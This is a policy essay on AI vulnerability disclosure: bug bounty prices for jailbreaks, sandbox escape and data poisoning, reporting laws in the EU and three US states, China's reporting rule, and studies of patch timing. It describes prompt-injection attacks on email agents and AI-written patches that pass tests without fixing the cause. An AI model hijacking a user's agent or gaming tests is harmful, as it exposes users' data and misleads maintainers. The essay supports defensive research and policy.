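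Policies have changed since that study, whose data end in August 2025. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers leaks of proprietary information, ways around account suspensions, and prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The highest award is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that makes payment less likely for the flaws that are hardest to repair.

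The largest sums go to invited researchers who defeat safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five test questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the private programme permanent.

Under rules dated May 2026, Anthropic's public programme pays for reports of flaws in its code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, which finders can report by email. The company has paid for jailbreaks separately, by invitation. It first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields, then raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

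Google excludes jailbreaks too, but runs a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for reports of ways to misuse its products. Piao and colleagues report that the program grades them by likely impact and probability.

0DIN's *Program Scope* includes a public price list that covers common jailbreaks. Getting past a model's safeguards earns $500 to $1,000, escaping from the restricted environment in which a model runs code earns $2,500, and planting misleading content in the data a model uses or produces earns $5,000. The top price, $15,000, is for extracting the model's weights. Under terms updated in October 2026, 0DIN also considers a report's quality and timing.

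OpenAI can pay at least fifty times as much for a biological jailbreak as 0DIN pays for a routine one. The gap is reasonable if the biological jailbreak works across a whole dangerous subject. But flaws between these extremes often have no obvious buyer, especially when a model gives harmful advice that involves neither an attacker nor a weapon.

### A flaw that several developers share

Suppose a jailbreak works on three developers' models, and fixing it is worth $40,000 to the first, $20,000 to the second and $10,000 to the third. Each would like the others to pay the finder and share the details. If all three wait, the finder gets nothing for information worth a combined $70,000 to them.

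AI developers don't forward vulnerability reports to each other by default. Separate bounties partly solve this by giving someone who finds a flaw in one model a reason to test other companies' models for it. Paying for the same discovery several times is worthwhile because each payment buys a repair to a different product. However, the finder has no financial reason to test the model of a company that pays nothing, such as a small developer of open-weight models.

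Secrecy terms can also prevent the finder from approaching the others. Anthropic asks finders not to tell third parties about a flaw until it gives written permission, but it promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. OpenAI's biological programme requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings. Unless the agreement makes an exception, a winner who discovers that the same prompt works on a competitor's model may be unable to warn that competitor, and either model could endanger the public.

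A shared fund would fit the problem better. If the three developers agreed on a price of $35,000 and split it in proportion to their benefit, they would pay $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000, half of what each gains. Each would be tempted to understate its benefit, so the fund should base the shares on something outsiders can check, such as revenue or number of users. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks and could run such a fund.

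They would also need to agree on how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. Anthropic is working on a common version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026).

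However, a severity scale needs some adjustment before it can be used to set payments. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for how easily attackers can obtain it, so it may rank below one that anybody could stumble on. That ranking is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but basing payments on it would give the least to the people who did the most work. A fund could use the first two measures to judge the benefit of a repair, then add something for how hard the jailbreak was to find.

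Developers should pay for most flaws, since they sell the product and profit from the repair. But they will probably pay too little for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. The loss in Gal-Or and colleagues' formula is the developer's own, which excludes most of the harm to people who never used the model. Governments therefore have good reason to add to the reward, and to fund bounties for developers who cannot afford them. Rewards for flaws in shared software components have a similar gap. When Anthropic coordinates a repair that another organisation carries out, the finder gets $100 at Anthropic's discretion, however many products the repair protects.

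### Cheap discovery and poor reports

AI tools reduce the work of finding flaws, so developers no longer need to pay much for the easy ones. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Firefox's new rules favour original research over reports that repeat the results of open-source tools or Mozilla's internal checks.

Difficult flaws could become more expensive. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, tools that help researchers and attackers equally speed up the race between them but don't otherwise change it. If the tools help attackers more, the developer has to raise its bounty to keep up. OpenAI doubled its reward for biological jailbreaks, which would fit a widening price gap between easy and hard flaws, although stronger safeguards may have made the task harder.

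Easier discovery has also made it easier to submit worthless reports. Oyama and colleagues collect several examples. The queue at the bounty platform Bugcrowd grew by 334% in three weeks. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Other programmes have made it harder to take part. GitHub requires a working demonstration, Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a payment, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. Anthropic reserves the right to close unproven AI-written reports.

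Such rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues add this burden to Gal-Or and colleagues' model, along with the developer's cost of checking reports. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs nothing, the developer's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find vulnerabilities first more often. As checking becomes more expensive, the savings from a shorter queue grow until they outweigh the extra damage. Developers with more to lose from a breach need higher checking costs before the rules save them money.

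This result assumes that the developer leaves its bounty unchanged. In Oyama and colleagues' example, a developer that keeps adjusting the bounty never benefits from the rules, because it can discourage reports by offering less. The exact turning point depends on quantities that exist only in the model, so a company can't check whether it has passed that point.

Demands for proof can also exclude valid reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty because the reviewers wanted evidence of exploitation, which would have required an attack. The same problem arises in AI safety, where the clearest proof that a jailbreak gives useful help with a weapon is a set of correct instructions for making one. OpenAI's fixed test questions are a reasonable way to avoid this, since a finder can prove that a jailbreak works on a task the company has chosen.

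Some of the money spent on bounties might do more good as rewards for building better tools to find vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, based on work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, found that such rewards shrink attackers' stock of unknown vulnerabilities more efficiently than bounties do. It still found bounties useful, particularly for less mature software, which includes most AI agents. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so its finding in favour of tools is more credible than its finding in favour of bounties.

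AI developers can handle a large number of reports about model behaviour more easily than curl's volunteers can. They can automatically run a submitted prompt a hundred times, discard it if it rarely works, and otherwise group it with others that exploit the same weakness. Experts then only have to judge how harmful the remaining outputs are. A developer that automates these steps has less need for deposits and entry barriers, which would turn away some of the people most likely to find a serious flaw before an attacker does.

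## The case for compulsory reporting to governments

A bounty can persuade someone to report a vulnerability to the developer, but the developer may still tell nobody else. Supporters of compulsory reporting want a law requiring developers to report vulnerabilities to a public authority, which could then warn the people at risk or press the developer to fix the flaw.

Supporters of compulsory reporting mainly argue that a developer bears only part of the harm its flaws cause. Suppose a flaw in an agent is likely to cost the developer $1 million in lost business and cost its customers and their clients $9 million. Redesigning the agent would remove the flaw but cost the developer $3 million. The developer saves $2 million by leaving the agent alone, although the redesign would make everyone together $7 million better off.

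A government has powers that other recipients of vulnerability reports lack, though reporting to it changes nothing unless it acts on the report. CERT/CC can only ask a developer for information, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share what they choose. A government can fine a company for not reporting, and can warn hospitals and power companies that belong to no sharing group. California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

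### What five laws require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general duty to report vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must also report severe security incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting platform, specifies that there must be reliable evidence of exploitation by a malicious actor, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. A manufacturer that fixes a vulnerability before anyone exploits it doesn't have to report it, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The Act covers products and the remote processing they depend on, so it generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through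 a website.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The article will therefore probably cover few systems until those dates. A separate provision requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

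California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. All three require reports of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
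- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur without anyone suffering harm.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
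|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | Fixed vulnerabilities, in a European database |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National market regulator or AI Office | No regular report |
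| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 |

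California's duty is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details in the table come from the Assembly's version of the amending bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, and its full text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

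None of the five laws requires a developer to report a vulnerability it knows about if nobody has exploited it. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 published in April 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried, according to Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). A developer that found such a jailbreak in its own model could lawfully keep it to itself under all five laws. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably didn't meet the three states' definition either, since they apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

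The three state laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is the nearest thing to advance warning, since a summary might mention a serious weakness before it causes harm, but it covers internal use only.

### One vulnerability under all five laws

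Suppose a large AI company with its European headquarters in Dublin starts selling a new agent in January 2028, when all five laws apply. Customers install an app, and the model behind it runs on the company's servers. The agent reads email and handles files. In March, a researcher discovers that planted text can make it leak or alter confidential files.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 | State laws |
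|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The researcher tells the company | Voluntary report only | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March | Logs show that a criminal has stolen a customer's files | Early warning by 11 March, notification by 13 March | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| 20 March | An attacker alters a clinic's records and a patient dies | Update to the existing report | Report by 30 March if the agent is high-risk | Possibly a report: New York and Illinois by 23 March, California by 4 April |
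| 2 April | The company releases a fix | Final report by 16 April | Nothing new | Nothing new |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act guarantees a report. The report goes to Ireland's response team and to ENISA, and the Irish team passes it to its counterparts wherever the agent is sold. But for the first nine days, the vendor doesn't have to tell any authority about the vulnerability, and customers who could have restricted the agent may not hear about it either.

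A general email assistant probably isn't high-risk under Article 73, so the company might have nothing to report even after the death. If the company had sold the agent for ranking job applicants, the theft of their files might count as a breach of fundamental rights, and lawyers would have to decide whether it did before the reporting deadline. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so the report would go there.

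In the three states, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, so the company would have to report only if the attack counted as "loss of control" of the model, a phrase the laws don't define. An agent that follows a criminal's instructions is arguably out of its developer's control, but a company's lawyers could argue that the agent did what its design allowed. If the company realised beforehand that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

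The example also shows that much depends on when the company checks its logs. The European reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the problem, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint or a media report can also start it running. With hosted AI, most of the evidence of an attack is on the developer's servers, so a developer that rarely checks them will have less to report. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor for attacks.

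### A store of unfixed flaws

Critics worry about the vulnerability information a government accumulates. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the European platform as a constantly updated register of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses, and "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands.

How much a government store of vulnerability reports tempts attackers depends mostly on which vulnerabilities manufacturers must report. The average number of unfixed vulnerabilities in the store equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days a fix takes. Suppose manufacturers learn of 50,000 vulnerabilities a year, attackers exploit 1% of them before a fix, and fixes take 60 days. If the law covers only exploited vulnerabilities, the store would hold about 82 unfixed ones at any time.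 If it covers all of them, the store would hold about 8,200, most of them new to attackers.

The European form also limits what early reports must contain. At 24 hours, ENISA requires little more than the names of the manufacturer and product, a title, and whether the report concerns a vulnerability or an incident. Manufacturers must describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit at 72 hours, and must give a full description only in the final report, after a remedy exists. Someone who broke into the platform would therefore find few complete accounts of unfixed flaws, unless manufacturers had volunteered them.

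The early warning contains little detail, which helps secrecy but is bad for defenders. A response team can learn from it which company to call, but not what a hospital should switch off. Advice on what users can do is compulsory only at 72 hours. This order seems sensible, as long as reports of prompt injections and jailbreaks leave out the wording of the attack.

### China's 48-hour rule

The more serious fear is that a government will use the reports to attack. Most of the evidence comes from China, which has had a much broader reporting duty since 1 September 2021. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* give a product's maker two days to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report must describe the vulnerability's technical characteristics and the affected versions.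 The regulations also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced where the reports go. The ministry's platform shares them with China's national response team, and through that team's partners they can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that hacks foreign targets. Microsoft had already written in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese state groups had increased their use of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year.

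Cary and Del Rosso show that the intelligence service can get the reports, and Microsoft shows that attacks increased at about the time we would expect if the rule had contributed. Neither matched a particular report to a later attack, and Chinese groups had other sources of vulnerabilities, including their own researchers. An intelligence service with access to such reports would be unlikely to ignore them, but nobody outside China can say how much the rule has helped it.

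The rule may also discourage finders from going to the developer first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a component of many programs, to the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the vulnerability to it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j in 2022, was concerned that the two-day rule would give the Chinese government time to exploit vulnerabilities before defenders could patch them.

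This evidence weighs heavily against a duty to report every known vulnerability, but less heavily against the European law. Once a criminal is exploiting a flaw, it is no longer fully secret, and customers have more to gain from a warning. Some danger remains, because an intelligence service may still learn of a flaw it didn't know about.

For AI systems, the danger is greatest with prompt injection. A government that knew how to make a popular assistant forward private email would have a powerful tool for spying. Jailbreaks are less useful to a large state, which can train or download models without safeguards.

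### Limits on use and delayed reporting

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts published an open letter against its 24-hour reporting rule. They asked legislators to bar agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attack, to start the 24 hours only once a fix or other protection was available, and to exempt vulnerabilities that only good-faith researchers had exploited. The final Act's definition of active exploitation meets the last request, but the 24-hour deadline remains.

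Requiring reports only after a fix would leave attackers much less to steal, but the authority couldn't warn anyone during the most dangerous period, which for EchoLeak might have lasted five months. The EU instead lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds. In rarer cases, ENISA itself gets only part of the 72-hour notification. A delegated act of December 2025 specifies the grounds for delay. This seems a better compromise, because one authority can still act while fewer people hold the details.

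Limits on use are harder to enforce, since an outsider can't see what an intelligence service does with a report, but they are still worth having. The 2015 US law on voluntary sharing bars regulators from using shared information for enforcement, and a reporting law could limit intelligence services in the same way. By contrast, all three state laws let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, including federal agencies. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" security risks first, but the provisions on passing reports along don't restrict what a federal recipient may do with them.

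The same laws restrict the public much more, barring them from obtaining incident reports through records requests. In California, even the copies that legislators receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. This weakens the original argument for compulsion, because if the state neither warns customers nor presses the developer, the developer in the opening example still has no reason to pay for the redesign. A yearly anonymised total won't help a customer decide whether to restrict an agent, so the authority should also promptly publish advice on protections.

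### People outside the companies

Compulsory reporting also depends on somebody finding the flaw, and the state laws do little to help the people who look for flaws. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a leading AI model.

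Disclose.io expects the laws to hinder security research indirectly. They require developers to write plans for preventing catastrophic cyberattacks but give them little reason to check whether a researcher has permission to test a system. A developer may therefore refuse any request that looks like hacking, even an authorized one. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and AI companies were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills. An ordinary security test also could not come close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Still, a company trying to prevent the worst attacks has to restrict the abilities that make them possible, and researchers need the same abilities to find flaws in agents.

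Connecticut's law handles authorised testing best. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, or access beyond what was authorised, that impairs data or a system, so an authorised test doesn't qualify. Developers therefore don't have to plan for such tests as a risk, but the law doesn't stop them from treating the tests as misuse.

Outsiders can report to the state, though only about incidents. California's portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials in all three states must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review everyone else's. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A researcher who found the vulnerability in the Dublin company's agent would have no incident to report on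 1 March, and no protection under California's law if the company closed their account. The European platform is more useful to this researcher because anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability there before an attacker has used it.

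## Whether publication makes developers fix flaws

Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws partly to make developers fix them, and coordinated disclosure relies on the threat of publication. Both approaches assume that developers fix flaws sooner when the public knows about them or soon will. The best evidence for this comes from software patches in the early 2000s.

### Patches from 2000 to 2003

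*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly developers patched vulnerabilities before and after the public heard of them. It combined CERT and SecurityFocus records on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. Many of these affected several developers, so the data covered 1,429 vulnerability-developer pairs.

Comparing average patch times would have been misleading. Some developers still had no patch when the study ended, and some vulnerabilities were secret for a few weeks and public afterwards. A *hazard model* can handle both problems. It estimates the chance that a developer releases a patch on a particular day, given that it hasn't released one yet. Such models usually look something like this:

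$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta D(t)+\gamma X}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the ordinary chance of a patch $t$ days after the developer hears of the flaw, and $X$ stands for other characteristics, such as severity. $D(t)$ is 0 while the flaw is secret and 1 once it is public, so a flaw published on day 20 counts as secret until that day and public from then on.

Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made developers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a developer with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw has a 26% chance of patching it within 30 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the 30-day chance rises to 53%. Real developers' chances change from week to week, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into days saved.

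They also found that open-source developers were faster than others and that severe flaws got quicker attention. Developers were slower to fix flaws that CERT had not disclosed. A notice from a well-known coordinator may put more pressure on a developer than a mailing-list post does, or CERT may just have chosen the more important flaws.

The study's main weakness is that the published flaws were not chosen at random. Publication looks less effective than it is when finders publish because the developer is slow, and more effective than it is when they wait until the patch is almost ready, since the patch would have appeared soon anyway. The model can adjust for severity, but not for what the finder knew about the developer's progress. Developers were also already under some pressure to fix many of the secret flaws, because CERT by then normally published after 45 days. The study therefore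 provides little evidence about how developers treat a flaw that they expect to stay secret forever.

### A reanalysis with the opposite result

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data that Arora and colleagues released. A simple plot showed that public vulnerabilities stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suspected that people reported the most dangerous flaws privately and that developers fixed those first, so he fitted a hazard model that adjusted for severity, year and type of developer. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer to appear, or 63% longer in a later version of the model, which would support Arora and colleagues.

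However, he seems to have read the model backwards. In this type of model, a ratio above 1 means the patch comes sooner, so his average ratio of 1.35 for private reports would mean that developers patched those flaws faster. This reading fits his ratios for open-source developers and severe flaws, which are also above 1, because Arora and colleagues found faster patching in both cases.

The average also doesn't show how much the ratio changed over time. His published coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, developers patched privately reported flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003, so by the last year they were patching public flaws faster.

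This is a reason to doubt that "two and a half times" holds everywhere, but only a weak reason to think that publication slows developers down. The blogger described the model's quality as very poor and did not calculate margins of error for the combined effect. He evidently used a different data set from the main study, since his contains 2,081 patches and the study had only 1,429 pairs. His data came from a public vulnerability database, which a private report usually enters only when somebody publishes it, often together with the patch. Private reports that developers ignored are therefore missing, which makes private reporting look faster than it was.

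### Why publicity might move a developer

Publication could push developers to fix flaws by costing them money. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) examined about 146 announcements that affected 18 listed companies. It used an *event study*, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

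The average company lost about 0.63% of its value, or $0.86 billion, on the day of the announcement. These averages imply a typical company worth well over $100 billion, so the result mostly applies to very large companies. Companies lost 0.8 percentage points more if they had no patch ready, and 0.75 points less if the flaw couldn't expose confidential information. Whether the company or an outsider had found the flaw made no significant difference.

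Telang and Wattal describe the developer's cost as the cost of the patch plus $\lambda$ times the users' losses, where $\lambda$ is the share of those losses that the developer bears through lost sales or reputation. Publication should raise $\lambda$, because customers can't punish a developer for a flaw they don't know about. Suppose a flaw will cost users $10 million. If the developer bears 5% of that while the flaw is secret and 30% once it is public, a $2 million patch saves the developer money only after publication.

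This fits prompt injection in office assistants rather well, because the customers are the victims, the flaw exposes confidential data, and they can switch to another product. It fits jailbreaks poorly, because the people harmed are often not customers, so $\lambda$ may stay near zero however much publicity the flaw gets.

A fall in the share price also doesn't prove that a developer fixes flaws sooner. Because the price falls further when no patch is ready, the developer has a motive to fix the flaw quickly, but also to persuade the finder to stay quiet for longer.

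Developers may also respond to each other. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of developers and found that patch times depended both on direct rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that had it. Rivals could matter because customers compare how fast each company reacts. The effect of companies in other markets could arise because the first patch shows attackers where to look, which leaves everyone else's customers exposed.

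For a flaw that transfers between AI models, this suggests that a finder who gets one developer to act may lead the others to act sooner. But a developer can change a hosted model without anyone noticing, so its competitors may feel pressure to act only if it announces the fix.

### How AI developers respond to reports

The evidence on AI models and agents is mostly researchers' accounts of their own disclosures. These accounts have no comparison group like the one in Arora and colleagues' study.

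*Whisper Leak* (2025) is the most useful account for transferable flaws. It describes a weakness that lets someone watching a user's encrypted traffic guess what the user is discussing with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to contact them. The researchers published their findings in November.

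The four named fixes all came before publication, so the details didn't have to be public for those developers to act. The developers may have acted because they expected publication, because they cared about their users, or because a competitor had moved first. The account doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

Makers of email agents did worse. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt-injection vulnerabilities reported to 67 of them. All four makers of agent frameworks, the toolkits on which other companies build, acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which the paper omits so that attackers can't use them to find targets. None of those vulnerabilities had a fix when the paper appeared.

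Companies' written policies give some idea of why they decline. In Piao and colleagues' sample, two companies said they couldn't fix some AI flaws, while far more called the behaviour normal, harmless or hard to reproduce. A company may find it easier to call a flaw harmless than to admit it can't fix it, so inability is probably more common than the policies suggest. Still, most of these companies disputed that they had a problem, and a public demonstration can change a company's mind about that.

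Developers also decline to fix some flaws that are reported individually. Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had declined to fix a flaw in its Claude Desktop extensions that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything.

### Whether the fixes hold

A developer may respond to publicity by releasing a fix that does not solve the problem. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,080 security fixes for ordinary software, in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

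There seems to be no comparable figure for AI models. Microsoft found further problems after its first attempt to fix EchoLeak, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. It is also less clear what would count as a failed fix. Suppose a developer reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%. That is a large improvement, but someone who can make 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A retest therefore has to measure how often the attack works, using new wordings as well as the reported one.

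AI tools can speed up repairs by writing patches faster than people can, but those patches may be incomplete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on six serious and complex software vulnerabilities. Both had a low rate of complete fixes. They often protected only some of the vulnerable parts of a program, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rate may have improved. A developer under public pressure to respond quickly can make the same mistake with a model's safeguards, by blocking the published examples and calling the flaw fixed.

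### Developers who won't and developers who can't

A flaw can stay open for several reasons, and publication does something different in each case.

| Why the flaw stays open | What outsiders would see | What publication can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't consider it worth fixing | A refusal, or a policy that excludes it | Make inaction more expensive |
| The developer lacks the staff | Friendly replies, few fixes and a growing backlog | Move this flaw ahead of others |
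| Nobody knows a complete fix | Several partial fixes | Warn users and attract researchers |

The shortage of staff is easiest to see in open-source software. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He found that, as of 2 November 2026, 217 vulnerabilities were marked as fixed, while 4,866 more had been sent to maintainers.

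The true picture is somewhat better than that. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 629 patched flaws for the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this higher number includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. It may also include some fixes that would have appeared anyway, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, when Garrity (2026) wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it had since gained about 208. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead emphasizes that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September.

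More than half of the reports were also less than two months old in November, because maintainers had received only about 2,300 by early September. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, although it reached 148 days in the latest quarter. But even if all 629 patches had been for reports received by early September, nearly three-quarters of those reports would still have been open.

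The backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities is growing quickly. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to a message that Openwall (2026) archived. From then until November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

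Maintainers had acknowledged most of Anthropic's reports (3,635 of the 5,087 on the dashboard), but at least 3,000 of the acknowledged reports had no patch. Anthropic has said the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage, report, design and deploy patches. Anthropic is short of staff too. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

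Some of the missing fixes have other explanations. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and warns that they may include false positives. Of 34 reports that the curl project had published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. Maintainers may also decline to fix a real bug that attackers can't normally reach. KIberblick, which runs a scanner of its own, says that developers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. That is about eight reports per project, roughly the same as Anthropic's average, so the number of reports may matter less than how well someone has checked them first. (KIberblick has an obvious interest in saying so.)

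Publicity may attract volunteers to an open-source project, but it can't give an overworked maintainer more hours. Suppose a project fixes two flaws a week. If publicity moves a flaw from 81st place in the queue to the front, the project fixes it 40 weeks sooner, but each of the 80 flaws it overtakes waits half a week longer, so the total waiting time is unchanged. This is still worthwhile if the published flaw is the most dangerous one, but if someone publishes every overdue flaw at once, none of them gets priority.

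Better sorting of flaws can achieve more than pressure here. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) estimates that fixing severe flaws first, with no extra staff, would cut their waiting time by 227 days in Apache's projects and 59 days in Mozilla's. This approach requires reliable severity ratings. In one comparison that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Poor reports also take maintainers' time to sort. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) includes this effect in a queueing model in which sorting gets worse as the queue becomes overloaded.

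Large companies seem to cope much better with a rise in disclosures. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined big American technology firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian firms without access, yet they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

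Several of those firms, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, also develop AI models. When one of them leaves a flaw in its model for months, the main reason is more likely to be that it considers the flaw unimportant or doesn't know how to remove it than that it is short of security staff. Publication may help in the first case, but in the second it mainly helps users protect themselves. Small makers of agents are harder to judge. The 45 application makers that hadn't acknowledged the email-agent researchers may have been unwilling, or may have had nobody assigned to read the reports.

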